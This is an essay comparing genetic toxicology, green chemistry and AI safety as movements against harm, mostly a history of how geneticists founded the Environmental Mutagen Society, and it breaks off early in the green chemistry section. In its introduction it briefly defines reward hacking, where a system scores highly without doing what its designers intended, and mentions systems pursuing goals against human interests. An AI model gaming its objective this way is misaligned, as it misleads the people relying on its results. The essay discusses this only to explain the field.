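# Genetic toxicology, green chemistry and AI safety compared as scientific movements against harm

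## What the three fields share, and the terms for comparing them

Genetic toxicology, green chemistry and AI safety are fields of research whose founders wanted to prevent a harm that science had helped to make possible. Genetic toxicologists test chemicals and other agents for damage to genes and chromosomes. Green chemists design products and processes that involve fewer hazardous substances. AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm, including severe harm from advanced systems, and how to prevent it. In each field, a fairly small group had to convince other scientists that the problem deserved their time, and then find money, jobs and official attention for the people who took it up. Sociologists have examined how genetic toxicologists and green chemists did this. AI safety is younger and less settled, which makes the older cases worth studying but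 the comparison harder.

### Three fields and their parent disciplines

A mutagen is an agent, such as a chemical or radiation, that causes changes in genetic material. In 1941 the geneticist Charlotte Auerbach and the pharmacologist John Michael Robson discovered, through wartime research on mustard gas, that chemicals could be mutagens. The sociologist Frickel (2004) recounts in *Chemical Consequences* that for more than two decades afterward, geneticists treated these chemicals as laboratory tools for producing mutations and learning how genes work. In the late 1960s a small group of geneticists began to warn that mutagens were also present in products people presumed safe, including pesticides, food preservatives, cosmetics and medicines. Standard toxicity tests did not measure genetic damage. The group most feared mutations in germ cells (sperm, eggs and the cells that form them), because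 parents can pass these mutations to their children and they can stay in the population for generations. The group founded the Environmental Mutagen Society in 1969, and within about seven years genetic toxicology was an established field. By the time Allen (2005) reviewed Frickel's book, US regulators routinely expected genetic toxicology tests on new drugs.

Green chemistry dates from the 1990s and began closer to government. In the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, the US Congress made it national policy to prevent pollution at its source wherever feasible, with treatment and disposal as fallbacks. According to *Principles of Green Chemistry*, a Penn State course page, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Science Foundation started a green chemistry programme in 1991. In 1998 the chemists Paul Anastas and John Warner published the field's best-known text, a book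 with twelve principles of design. The field aims to prevent a broader range of harms than genetic damage, including poisoning, fires, explosions and waste that persists in the environment. The EPA's *Basics of Green Chemistry* describes green chemistry as a philosophy that applies to every area of chemistry, not a separate branch.

AI safety took shape as a field in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces its first arguments further back, to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that an AI with general abilities at or above human level might pose to humanity's survival. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave machine-learning researchers a list of technical problems to work on. One was reward hacking, where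 a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The harms that researchers now study include biased or hateful output, help with terrorism, and systems that pursue goals at odds with human interests. People disagree about which of these harms belong under the name "AI safety".

Each movement has a parent discipline, the established field whose work gives rise to the harm the movement opposes. The parent discipline is genetics for genetic toxicology, chemistry for green chemistry, and machine learning for AI safety, though these three relationships differ in important ways.

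Geneticists used mutagens and explained why they were dangerous, but industry introduced most of the chemicals that caused concern. The dispute within genetics was therefore over what geneticists should study, and those who raised the alarm were not asking colleagues to stop making anything. Frickel describes a discipline committed to basic research, in which activists urged their peers to take up applied work and to share the study of mutation with toxicologists and others.

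Chemists are closer to the harm because they design the substances that can cause it. A call for safer chemistry concerns how they do their ordinary work, and a chemist who accepts it has to change what they do in the lab.

AI safety is close to its parent discipline, machine learning, as green chemistry is to chemistry. Machine-learning researchers build the systems that AI safety researchers worry about. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that most research on preventing harm from current systems targets the development process, for instance by removing dangerous material from a model's training text. But the founders of genetic toxicology were mostly working geneticists, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky came from outside machine learning, so AI safety had to get into its parent discipline as well as reform it.

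### Hazard, risk and who has to act

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard and risk, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Risk is the chance and size of actual harm, which depends on both the hazard and the exposure. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) defines the terms in much the same way, though its *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk* notes that definitions vary between disciplines.

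The section *Reduction of Risk* in Stanley Manahan's chemistry textbook on LibreTexts illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with a solvent for cleaning grease off metal parts. The solvent is flammable, evaporates easily and is somewhat toxic. In a sealed can on a shelf, it is a hazard but poses very little risk. Once a worker opens the can and breathes the vapour day after day, there is a real risk of nerve damage, and a spark could start a fire. The workshop can lower the risk with ventilation and masks, which leave the solvent as hazardous as before, or remove the hazard by switching to a non-toxic detergent in water.

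Manahan writes the relation as a formula:

risk = F(hazard × exposure)

Halving the hazard or halving the exposure reduces the product inside the brackets by the same amount, but the formula leaves out who has to make the reduction and how often. A chemist who replaces a hazardous solvent makes one decision, and everyone downstream benefits without having to know about it. If the solvent stays in use, keeping people away from it takes effort from each worker on each shift, from supervisors who check, and from regulators who set exposure limits and send inspectors. Manahan compares this to a laboratory instructor who must nag students to keep their goggles on, and whose nagging does not protect a visitor who walks in without any.

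Workplace safety officials reached a similar ranking. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the CDC, the US public health agency, puts eliminating a hazard first and substitution second, followed by engineering controls such as ventilation, then work rules, and finally protective equipment. Work rules and equipment rank low because they need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Elimination and substitution are often hard to fit into an existing process, but they may be the simplest and cheapest options while the process is still being designed. This is the practical reason an emphasis on hazard moves responsibility towards designers.

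An accident at a chemical plant in Warsaw, Indiana, which Penn State uses as a teaching case, shows how exposure control can fail. The plant made car-washing products and stored methanol, a toxic and flammable alcohol. It had monitored tanks, a second layer of containment and trained staff. Then a fire set off explosions that ruptured the tanks. As a last control on exposure, officials evacuated the area and banned use of a nearby lake. If the plant had used a harmless substitute for methanol, the rupture would have been much less serious.

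Hazard reduction is not always the right answer. Manahan admits that safer materials can cost a good deal more and that for some uses they do not exist. A substitute may also introduce a new danger. And a designer can remove a hazard only after somebody has found it. Genetic toxicologists use tests to identify hazardous chemicals, other people then decide whether to ban, replace or contain them, and green chemists work on the replacements.

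AI safety researchers do something like both. Changing how developers train a model resembles hazard reduction, while filters that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs resemble ventilation and goggles. The resemblance is loose because what a model does varies with the instructions and tools that users give it, whereas a solvent has much the same toxicity whoever buys it. If designers should be responsible for safety, it also helps a great deal for them to understand their designs. Chemists can sometimes tell which part of a molecule makes it useful and which part makes it toxic, and so redesign it. Machine-learning researchers train a system first and then have to find out how it works. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a line of research, interpretability, that exists because a system's behaviour alone may not give enough assurance.

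### What counts as a scientific movement

Much of the sociology here goes back to Frickel and Gross (2005). *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* defines such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". A group of researchers who extend accepted work without resistance is not a movement in this sense, however large it grows. Frickel and Gross add that movements are political, because a new programme takes money, attention and standing from others, and that they are temporary, because a movement ends when it fails or becomes an ordinary field.

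They then offer four propositions about when movements arise and succeed. In plain words:

1. **Complaints from the top.** A movement is more likely to arise when high-status scientists are unhappy with the main direction of their field. They have reputations to spend, and a junior researcher who made the same complaint would risk far more.
2. **Resources.** Success is more likely when members can get research money, jobs, prestige and places to publish.
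3. **Places to recruit.** Laboratories, conferences and graduate departments bring members into lasting contact with people who might join.
4. **Framing.** Members have to present their ideas so that other scientists recognize a concern of their own in them.

The list reflects the view that good ideas are necessary for science to change, but that they win when their supporters organize. In a 2014 interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization working on AI safety, so at least one person in that field was already reading this sociology.

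Muehlhauser introduced the propositions as "merely a starting point", though promising in light of the case studies behind them. Frickel agreed that case studies are not designed to produce general knowledge, and he wanted more explicitly comparative work. A philosopher's essay, *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), criticizes the phrase "general theory" more harshly. It objects that Frickel and Gross list conditions that help or hinder movements but give little detail on how particular institutions and networks brought about a particular change.

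Two further cautions apply to these cases. Frickel published his history of genetic toxicology a year before the theory appeared, so a good fit between them does not independently test the theory. All three fields also survived, and a condition present in every success may have been present in failures too. Frickel and Gross drew on failed movements as well as successful ones for this reason. The propositions are best used as a guide to what to examine.

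### Four questions, and the evidence for answering them

*How did the movement win legitimacy?* *New academic fields as social movements*, which offers a rival model of how fields form, holds that newcomers gain standing partly by argument and partly by following the norms of established neighboring fields. Artificial intelligence, the parent field of AI safety, is one of the movements it studies. Fields that warn of harm also have to convince officials and the public, and their legitimacy with either audience affects their legitimacy with the other. Frickel found that the mutagen activists relied on the science to make their campaign credible and on the public danger to justify funding the science.

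*How did it become tied to regulators?* The four propositions cover the state only as a source of resources, which is too little for these fields. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 brought mutagenicity into the EPA's testing requirements for new chemicals and, according to Frickel, created a market for what genetic toxicologists knew. The EPA sponsored green chemistry from the beginning.

*Where did its researchers work?* A field needs an institutional home, meaning the laboratories, departments, agencies or firms that employ its researchers and train their successors. Frickel classes genetic toxicology as an interdiscipline, a field that maintains itself through regular exchange with several others. American disciplines usually have university departments and control the job market for their own PhDs. Interdisciplines are more often housed in institutes, centres and programmes, which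 are easier to close. Employers also influence what their researchers study.

*Did it keep its founding aim?* By this I mean the harm that the first members set out to prevent.

Frickel and Gross count a movement as successful when it gains prestige and a stable place in science, but a field can have both while its purpose changes. By the 1980s, genetic toxicology had shifted from concern about heritable damage to research on the causes of cancer. In *More than a Scientific Movement* (2018), a sociological study of green chemistry, Maxim similarly worries that a label flexible enough to suit every funder might lose its environmental meaning.

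The evidence on these questions is uneven. For genetic toxicology it is mainly historical. Frickel worked from archives, administrative records, scientists' personal files and transcripts of congressional hearings, and interviewed participants for one to five hours each. Memories of a decades-old campaign are unreliable, and Frickel seldom used the interviews as primary evidence and checked factual statements against documents or other interviews where possible. The account focuses on the United States between about 1968 and 1976, so it is strongest on how the field began.

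The evidence on green chemistry comes more from interviews. Earlier studies had relied largely on institutional history and on what the field's leaders said about it. Maxim interviewed 70 researchers, 34 American and 36 French, in 2013 and 2014. Nearly all were academics, and all already described their work as green chemistry. Their answers show what the label meant to people who used it, but provide much less information about chemists who ignored it or about industry. Both chemical fields also have statutes, agency records and published measurements that can be used to check what participants believed they had achieved.

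AI safety is closer to its beginnings than the other two fields are. Researchers have to rely on surveys, fieldwork and documents from developers and governments, many of which have a stake in how the field looks. One of the more detailed studies is a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found a close-knit community with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of everyone thinking alike. They mainly studied the part of the field with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, so their findings may apply less well to university laboratories or company safety teams.

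## Archives and membership lists: how geneticists organized against environmental mutagens

Frickel built *Chemical Consequences* around the long delay between the discovery of chemical mutagens and the campaign against them. He searched documents for who tried to raise the alarm and who turned them away, which helps to explain the decisions people made. Sociologists often chart a wave of protest by counting marches and strikes, but scientists who want to change their field seldom march, so Frickel counted papers, conferences and society members instead. These counts help to show whether anyone outside a small circle of friends joined the campaign.

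### Mutagens as laboratory tools

Auerbach and Robson had their first results from exposing fruit flies to mustard gas by April 1941, but British censors held back the details until the war ended. They published a half-page note in *Nature* in 1944 that mentioned only "potent synthetic substances", and first named mustard gas in print in 1946.

By then geneticists already had a good way to make mutations. In 1927 H. J. Muller had shown that X-rays could raise the mutation rate in fruit flies roughly 150-fold. Geneticists began using chemicals for the same purpose. Chemicals were cheap and needed no X-ray machine, and drug companies often gave samples away. They were also more selective than radiation, so a researcher could choose a chemical for the kind of damage it did.

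One of the standard tests shows how far this work was from public health. Auerbach and Robson used a stock of flies that Muller had bred and named ClB. A ClB female carries a lethal defect on one of her two X chromosomes, and any son who inherits that chromosome dies. Her other X chromosome comes from a father treated with the chemical. If the treatment caused a lethal mutation on that chromosome, the rest of her sons also die, and even an untrained person can see that the culture contains only females.

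The method is clever, but it detects one class of mutation on one chromosome of one species, and nobody designed it to screen thousands of commercial products. Auerbach later said that testing large numbers of chemicals had never tempted her ("where would be the fun of this?"), because she was interested in the process of mutation.

Chemical mutagenesis also lacked a centre of its own. Researchers grouped themselves by organism, so a fly geneticist and a bacterial geneticist might use the same chemical and never compare results. Its main laboratories, at Edinburgh, Leiden and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, were radiation genetics laboratories that also worked with chemicals. Frickel compares this research to a cottage industry. Frederick de Serres, a geneticist at Oak Ridge, complained years later that a chemical would be popular briefly and prompt a burst of papers, and that the data were often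 too patchy to compare.

### Warnings nobody took up

A few people worried about chemical mutagens early. In 1950 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote to Muller that they might be as big a problem as the careless use of radiation, and in 1955 he made the case publicly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Most of their colleagues disagreed or gave the question little thought. In a 1954 textbook, James Neel and William Schull judged it unlikely that chemicals had much influence on human mutation rates, because the body regulates its own chemistry so well.

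The disagreement came into the open at a conference in Princeton in 1960. The pharmacologist Avram Goldstein argued that caffeine deserved attention as a possible human mutagen. Sol Goodgal, a microbiologist, objected that scientists should not raise issues without facts, and that there had been "too much said today on too few facts". Lederberg replied that nothing would be done unless somebody generated at least a little excitement among scientists. Goodgal was right that nobody knew how to apply results from bacteria to people, and nobody knew even by 1968. But Lederberg was also right that caution alone would not get more scientists to work on the problem, which almost nobody was studying.

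Institutions were no more receptive. Muller lectured at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1962, with little effect. Alexander Hollaender, who directed the Biology Division at Oak Ridge, approached his own sponsor, the Atomic Energy Commission, but it wanted radiation research. He then approached universities, the chemical manufacturers' association and the Genetics Society of America, without success.

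Frickel argues that new knowledge does not explain why the same message succeeded a few years later, because the essential facts about chemical mutagens had been available since about 1955. He also doubts that radiation research had crowded out work on chemicals, since the same laboratories did both. These arguments are good, but he is less convincing when he plays down the belief that only rare and very poisonous chemicals were dangerous. His counterexamples are a few early papers on mild mutagens such as caffeine, and a published paper is weak evidence of what most geneticists believed. Neel, whose textbook had been reassuring in 1954, was one of the campaign's prominent supporters by 1970, so at least one important person had changed his mind.

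Frickel attributes the geneticists' organizing mainly to changes in the institutions around them. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on the dangers of pesticides, had made federal agencies more willing to fund environmental research. Budgets were also tightening at the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories, so their directors had to look for other sponsors. In 1961 essentially all of Oak Ridge's research was nuclear. By 1969, 14 percent was non-nuclear work for outside agencies and foundations, most of it on environmental and health questions. At the other national laboratories the figure was below 1 percent. Pesticide research by an Oak Ridge geneticist would have been a distraction from the laboratory's mission in 1964, but by 1969 it helped to solve the laboratory's budget problem.

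The campaigners made much the same argument with much the same facts before and after the change, and it failed the first time. This comparison is better evidence than a success story usually provides, but it can't isolate the cause because money, public opinion and some geneticists' beliefs were all changing at the same time.

In December 1964 the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson wrote to President Johnson's science adviser, warning that mutagens which were not otherwise toxic could do serious damage before anyone noticed. The letter reportedly led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to put chemical mutagens before a panel of its genetics advisers in September 1966. James Crow, the University of Wisconsin geneticist who chaired the panel, wrote a report on the discussion that drew heavily on Meselson's arguments. The director of NIH twice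 declined to publish it. Crow told Frickel he could only guess why, but thought the agency may have feared that publication would commit it to research it did not want. The report finally got the geneticists' organizing started after it came out in June 1968 as "Chemical Risk to Future Generations" in a public-interest magazine, *Scientist and Citizen*. Seven of the fifteen people at the 1966 meeting became charter members of the new society.

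### Hollaender and the founding of the society

Hollaender had trained in physical chemistry, but by the 1960s he was mainly an organizer. At its peak his Biology Division employed 450 people, more than the biology divisions of all the other national laboratories combined, and scientists from Europe, Asia and Latin America came to work there. He knew officials in Washington and members of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1966 he gave up the directorship and stayed on as an adviser responsible for symposia and international activities, a job in which, Frickel writes, "he was paid to organize scientists".

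In 1967 he toured European laboratories to promote chemical mutagenesis research. In September 1968 about forty biologists met in Gaithersburg, Maryland, to discuss practical tests and ways of monitoring human populations, and they decided to form a society. The Environmental Mutagen Society (EMS) was founded in the first weeks of 1969, and by 1970 Hollaender was its president and Meselson its vice president.

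Participants tend to credit Hollaender's personality for this. Frickel gives more weight to his position, and doubts that founding the society required anyone so eminent. The founding took a quick survey of colleagues, a lawyer to draw up the papers, and 110 shares in the oil company Atlantic Richfield that Hollaender got from friends at a foundation. Frickel seems right about the founding, but he may underrate how much Hollaender's contacts helped afterwards, when the society needed senators, agencies and the National Academy to listen.

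The EMS also acquired an information centre, the Environmental Mutagen Information Center (EMIC), which opened at Oak Ridge in 1969 to collect and index the scattered literature on chemical mutagens. This was a modest step, because Oak Ridge already ran a network of such centres for other subjects, and EMIC became the seventeenth. Researchers in the field had not been reading each other's work, so a shared index was probably as useful to them as a conference.

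### What the counts show

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| EMS members | 87 (June 1969) | 276 (December 1969); 452 (a year after the first count) |
| Field-building events | fewer than 2 a year (1964–68) | 12 (1969); about 13 a year on average to 1976 |
| Index entries for chemical mutagens in the journal *Mutation Research* | 35 (1968) | 361 (1972) |
| Index entries for radiation in the same journal | 45 (1968) | 84 (1972) |

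Frickel corrects the index figures for the number of volumes *Mutation Research* published, which rose from two in 1968 to three in 1972. Per volume, entries for chemical mutagens rose from 17.5 to 120.3, an increase of 588 percent, while entries for radiation rose 24 percent. The 1968 average for chemical mutagens is not very reliable, since one volume had 27 entries and the other had 8, but the 1972 average is more than four times the higher count.

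The 1972 volumes contained 160 articles but 361 index entries for chemicals, presumably because an article that tested several chemicals produced several entries. The figures are good evidence that chemicals overtook radiation as a subject in the field's main journal, but much weaker evidence of how many researchers had changed what they did.

Frickel uses "field-building events" to mean conferences, workshops, new societies and similar events, which he collected from journals, laboratory reports and society newsletters. The EMS started its own newsletter in 1969, so a small workshop held in 1972 was more likely to be recorded than one held in 1966. Better record-keeping may therefore explain some of the jump from two events to twelve, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it. By 1976 there were eight more environmental mutagen societies or sections abroad, and the founding of a society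 is hard to overlook even when records are poor.

Membership grew partly because the EMS made joining easy. Dues were ten dollars a year, and in spring 1969 the society opened membership to people with relevant knowledge but no training in genetics. It then advertised in journals that toxicologists and cancer researchers read. The figure of 452 members therefore measures only how many people were interested enough to pay the dues.

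Of the 276 members on the December 1969 list, 119 worked in universities and medical schools, 57 in government research institutions, and 44 in industry laboratories. Forty lived outside the United States, and 24 were women. Members who gave a department or discipline listed 31 between them, from botany to paediatrics.

The leaders were a narrower group. More than half of the 24 officers and councillors in August 1970 worked for government institutions, and most were geneticists or came from related fields of basic biology. About 70 percent were between 40 and 55, and all the academics had tenure. They were well established and had little to lose by organizing. They also had unusual access to Congress. In 1971 three EMS members testified at Senator Abraham Ribicoff's hearings on chemicals and human heredity, and afterwards he asked the society to assess what three federal agencies had told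 him about food safety standards.

### Making the case without human evidence

Crow's 1968 article gave the campaign its argument. He wrote that radiation might be only the visible part of an iceberg, with chemicals underneath. He warned that a chemical everyone thought harmless might turn out to be strongly mutagenic after large numbers of people had already used it, which he called a "genetic emergency". He also warned that many weak mutagens might raise the human mutation rate slightly without anyone noticing.

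The second danger comes from multiplying a small risk by a large population. Suppose a food preservative caused one extra harmful mutation in every 100,000 births. No doctor would detect it, yet there would be 1,000 such mutations in 100 million births, many of them recessive and able to stay hidden for generations. The absence of visible harm is therefore not reassuring. But this also makes the claim that weak mutagens are widespread very hard to refute, because we would see much the same thing if there were none.

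Frickel read the leading campaigners' lectures, testimony and editorials from 1968 to 1973 and sorted their claims by how strong the evidence was. The campaigners could show that workable tests existed, that several classes of chemicals caused mutations in those tests, that many of these chemicals were in ordinary use, and that large numbers of people were almost certainly exposed to them. He found nobody who disputed these claims.

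The geneticists could not show that the human mutation rate was rising, though many of them suggested it was. They also could not show that a chemical that damaged DNA in bacteria would damage human sperm or eggs, because species process chemicals differently and the same mutagen can affect them differently. Experiments on people would have settled the matter but were unethical. Studies of exposed populations, such as Neel and Schull's work on atomic-bomb survivors, were slow and imprecise.

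So the campaigners had to persuade several audiences by other means. They told geneticists that the chemicals on their shelves were also in the food supply. Meselson argued that geneticists already understood mutation far better than anyone understood cancer, and that uncertainty was "no excuse for doing nothing". The campaigners told toxicologists that genetics would help with problems they already had. Marvin Legator, who ran a laboratory at the FDA, pointed out that aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, caused birth defects and cancer as well as mutations, so people who studied tumours or malformed embryos ought to care about mutagens too. Frickel uses the term "frame translation" for this tactic of presenting genetics as a way for other scientists to reach their own goals.

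When addressing the public, the campaigners cited disasters that people already knew about, such as rivers full of dead fish and the children harmed by thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women had taken around 1960. These examples fairly illustrated what untested chemicals can do, but a listener could easily have mistaken them for evidence of genetic harm. Neither involved heritable damage, since the fish died of ordinary poisoning and thalidomide disrupts fetal development but is not a mutagen.

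Frickel thinks the message worked because it was flexible, and he shows that it varied with the setting. Neel told a National Academy symposium that society might have to accept some genetic damage in exchange for technology, provided it knew how much. Samuel Epstein, a Boston toxicologist and the EMS's secretary, said at the opening of a German laboratory that the harm to later generations might be incalculable, so the usual weighing of benefits against harms probably did not apply. Better evidence that campaigners fitted the message to the audience would be the same person saying different things to different audiences, since Neel and Epstein may simply have disagreed. If they did, the campaign held together because its members could leave open how much genetic damage is acceptable while agreeing that somebody should start measuring it.

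### Eugenic worries in environmental language

Some of the leaders had worried about the human gene pool long before they worried about pesticides. Eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity, fell into disgrace after the Nazi atrocities, and most American geneticists avoided it. Neel, Crow and Lederberg still thought a voluntary, non-racist version was worth discussing. Frickel argues that environmentalism gave them an acceptable way to express an old fear of genetic decline, and that the combination attracted other geneticists to the campaign.

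The evidence for the overlap with eugenics is strong. Crow wrote in 1965, three years before his article on chemicals, that early eugenics had been crude and that it was time for a more mature discussion. In the same piece, he wondered whether future generations would see his own the way his generation saw the pioneers who had destroyed the forests. Several of the campaign's texts also repeat a standard eugenic argument, that modern medicine weakens natural selection by keeping people with genetic diseases alive long enough to have children. De Serres was clearly concerned about more than pollution when he called such people "genetic defectives" in a talk in Tennessee and warned of the burden they might place on the population.

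The claim about recruitment is weaker. It needs evidence from the people who joined, such as letters or interviews explaining why they did, but Frickel mostly infers from the texts how their readers probably reacted. He words the point cautiously, as something that "may provide an additional important clue".

Much of the language also has a more ordinary explanation. Geneticists had spent the 1950s working out the heritable effects of radioactive fallout, and anyone trained in that work would talk about future generations, whether or not they had a view on who should have children. The campaign's remedies fit this explanation better. Crow asked for a database, new tests, routine testing of chemicals and the monitoring of exposed populations, which put demands on manufacturers and governments rather than parents. Frickel is probably right about what a few prominent founders thought, but we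 can only guess whether eugenics brought in many of the other members.

### A field without departments

Genetic toxicology developed in federal laboratories, which work on problems the government considers important. The field had no university departments of its own, so its researchers had to find another way to train people. Doctoral programmes in toxicology did not usually require genetics courses at the time, so the people best placed to run mutagenicity tests often did not know how.

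The EMS and its allies filled the gap with short courses. In the summer of 1970 about twenty senior people from industry and government agencies attended a symposium on the basics of testing at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. A three-day conference followed in Washington that autumn, for which the organizers expected more than 600 people, and in July 1971 Brown University hosted a longer workshop for specialists and senior technicians. The society also sponsored a series of manuals on detecting chemical mutagens, which reached ten volumes by 1986. Frickel argues that organizations such as these organized genetic toxicology.

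The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), a new part of NIH, became the field's second home after Oak Ridge. A 1965 plan for the institute barely mentioned genetics, but it gave the heads of research branches considerable freedom over their work, which mattered more. De Serres moved there from Oak Ridge in 1972 to run a mutagenesis branch. He used it to fund university research, organize training workshops in developing countries, and bring federal agencies together every month to compare their programmes. At a university, much of this would have required a department and several committees.

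Short courses had an advantage over a department because they reached toxicologists and technicians who already had jobs, and they took days or weeks where a doctorate takes years. They were much worse at producing new researchers, because a workshop teaches people to run a test that someone else invented. The field continued to depend on other disciplines' departments for those researchers and on federal agencies for most of its laboratories. Whether this produced better or worse science than a department would have is unknown. In a later book quoted in the blog essay *The sociology of scientific discipline formation*, Frickel and two co-editors complain that hardly any studies compare interdisciplinary research with the ordinary kind.

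Federal support could also end by administrative decision. A scientist whom NIH interviewed for an oral history in 2004 recalled that NIEHS had stopped funding a searchable database of the field's literature, very probably EMIC from the description, about five years earlier. The institute's genetic toxicology branch no longer existed either, and the scientist attributed the loss of the database partly to declining interest in the subject. This is one person's recollection. The decline may partly reflect the field's success, because regulators by then routinely expected mutagenicity tests, and routine tests need fewer people to research them.

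### Industry inside the society

The charter members of the EMS decided early to recruit company scientists, and by December 1969 the society had 44 members from industry laboratories, 16 percent of the total. No federal rule yet required companies to test new chemicals for mutagenicity, so these scientists had not joined to meet a legal requirement.

Hollaender thought companies that took part early would resist stricter regulation less when it came. The companies had their own reasons to join. A quick mutagenicity test cost far less than a cancer study, and a firm would rather learn that a compound was dangerous before spending years developing it. Membership also let them hear, and perhaps influence, what regulators were likely to ask for.

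Companies also contributed money. Frickel uses letters in the society's archive to reconstruct the list of sponsors for its second conference, in 1971. Fourteen firms gave, including Pfizer, Dow, Merck and Procter & Gamble. Five other companies and organizations that Hollaender or the treasurer had approached gave nothing, and neither did the US Department of Agriculture. No gift was larger than $500, and Frickel puts the total at roughly $6,000. One donor was the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, whose senior vice president, C. J. Kensler, sat on the EMS council.

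The positions that industry scientists came to hold are a better reason for concern than gifts of this size, which could pay for a meeting but were hardly enough to buy influence over a whole field. In August 1970 none of the officers and councillors worked for a chemical or drug manufacturer. Four years later members elected two scientists from for-profit firms to executive office, and by 1976 industry scientists were increasingly common on the editorial boards of the field's journals, including one that existed to publish test results. Some of them were helping to decide which findings counted as sound, and those findings could force their employers to give up a product.

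Hollaender recalled in 1982 that some academic members had complained about industry's presence. Frickel searched the archives for signs of a long dispute and found little. This is only weak evidence that members accepted the arrangement, because a society's files contain what its officers thought worth keeping, and members who objected could let their ten-dollar subscriptions lapse. The sources show that companies had access. Finding out whether that access changed any results would require comparing what company and independent laboratories reported about the same chemicals.

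The campaigners publicly accused industry of asking narrow questions about toxicity and keeping its data to itself. Bringing company scientists into the Environmental Mutagen Society (EMS) was one way to get this data, but it also made the society careful about appearing political. The EMS described itself to the tax authorities as an ordinary organization of scholars, and its officers tried to keep environmental politics out of the information it supplied, even while members testified to Congress and called for bans. A reputation for neutrality was useful to everyone involved, including the companies.

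### Insiders' histories and the sociologist's

Several participants have written histories of genetic toxicology. Frickel calls the explanation shared by most of those available to him seriously incomplete. They credit accumulating facts, better techniques such as the Ames test (a quick test that uses bacteria), Hollaender's leadership and public concern about the environment, which makes the field's emergence around 1970 seem inevitable. The ten years of refusals that Frickel documents support his criticism.

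In *Genes and Environment*, Yagi (2025) recounts the history of the Japanese sister society, whose journal he used to edit. He still leaves most of the people out of the 1960s, writing that concern about chemicals gradually grew and the idea of testing them gained momentum, but hardly mentioning who was responsible. He is more specific about Japan. Yataro Tajima, a radiation geneticist, left a 1968 congress in Tokyo convinced that the country needed organized research on chemical mutagens, and in 1970 he set up a team under the Ministry of Education that became the basis of the society. Where Yagi gives details, his history is much like Frickel's. Frickel lists a Japanese study group from 1971, however, while Yagi dates the society's founding meeting to October 1972. They may well be describing two stages of the same organization.

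Participants know things an outsider can easily miss, such as what a test could really detect or which colleagues people listened to. They are also good witnesses to their own aims. *Reflections on the Origins and Evolution of Genetic Toxicology*, which John Wassom and colleagues wrote for the EMS's fortieth anniversary, gives the founders' main goal as measuring the hereditary risk that environmental agents pose to human populations. Documents from 1969 give the same goal. But participants write for colleagues, and an anniversary is a poor occasion to bring up old quarrels or ask who paid for the conferences. Wassom and his co-authors admit that they may have left out people and events that others consider important.

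Frickel could use refusal letters, donor lists and proposals that the council had shelved, and he had no career in the field to defend. His method has limits too, since it is much easier for him to show that a test gained supporters than that it deserved them.

The two kinds of history are also not fully independent. Wassom ran EMIC, where Frickel had a desk during his research, and the figures for the growth of the literature come from Wassom's 1973 survey. David DeMarini, a geneticist who later wrote his own history of the society, gave Frickel his longest interview, commented on his entire dissertation and invited him to present his findings at an EMS conference. This help must have saved Frickel from technical mistakes, but it also makes agreement between his account and the insiders' weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

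### The society after its founders

The word "environmental" helped the society attract attention in 1969. One scientist told Frickel that it was simply trendy at the time. By the mid-1980s it had become a political liability, and some researchers wanted to stop using it for their work. In 1997 another interviewee complained that the society's name made it sound like "a green organization, an environmental advocacy group" and did not suggest that molecular biologists might feel at home there.

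The American society's members eventually added "Genomics" to its name, which is now the Environmental Mutagenesis and Genomics Society. Its European counterpart also changed its name, and according to Yagi the Japanese society did the same in 2021. He describes the American and European societies as open to researchers from any country, and he would like the Japanese society to be as well.

He also reports that printing the Japanese journal cost nearly three million yen a year, a heavy burden for a small society. The society moved the journal to a commercial open-access publisher and applied repeatedly for government grants, failing the first two times. A voluntary society can survive such lean years because it needs only an editor, some dues and a meeting. The American society has outlasted the NIEHS branch that once employed some of the field's leading researchers.

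As the field turned to cancer research, its members moved away from the concerns of Crow's article, and Allen notes that symposia and testimony about the gene pool gradually became less frequent. The founders had tried to prevent this. In 1970 the council repeatedly postponed proposals to widen the society's scope to cancer and birth defects, because some members feared that it would "dilute the genetic thrust of EMS". Forty years after the founding, in *Reflections on the Origins and Evolution of Genetic Toxicology*, Wassom and his co-authors returned to the original goal of measuring hereditary risk and asked how much of it the society had achieved.

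## Founding texts and interviews: how green chemistry spread and changed meaning

Green chemistry's founders, Paul Anastas and John Warner, also set out their aim in a 1998 book, *Green Chemistry: Theory and Practice*. They argued that a chemist who sketches a new synthesis on paper is already deciding whether workers will handle hazardous materials and whether somebody will have to dispose of toxic waste. Chemists usually made these decisions without noticing. Anastas and Warner wanted them to recognize these choices and design out the hazard before anyone built a factory.

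As Maxim explains in *Chemists’ Responsibility for the Health Impacts of Chemicals* (2017), chemists who made new molecules had traditionally considered what a substance could do and what it would cost to manufacture. Anastas and Warner asked them to weigh its effects on health and the environment at the same early stage. Their emphasis on hazard also gave chemists some of the responsibility for harm, which regulation had left to manufacturers, regulators and consumers.

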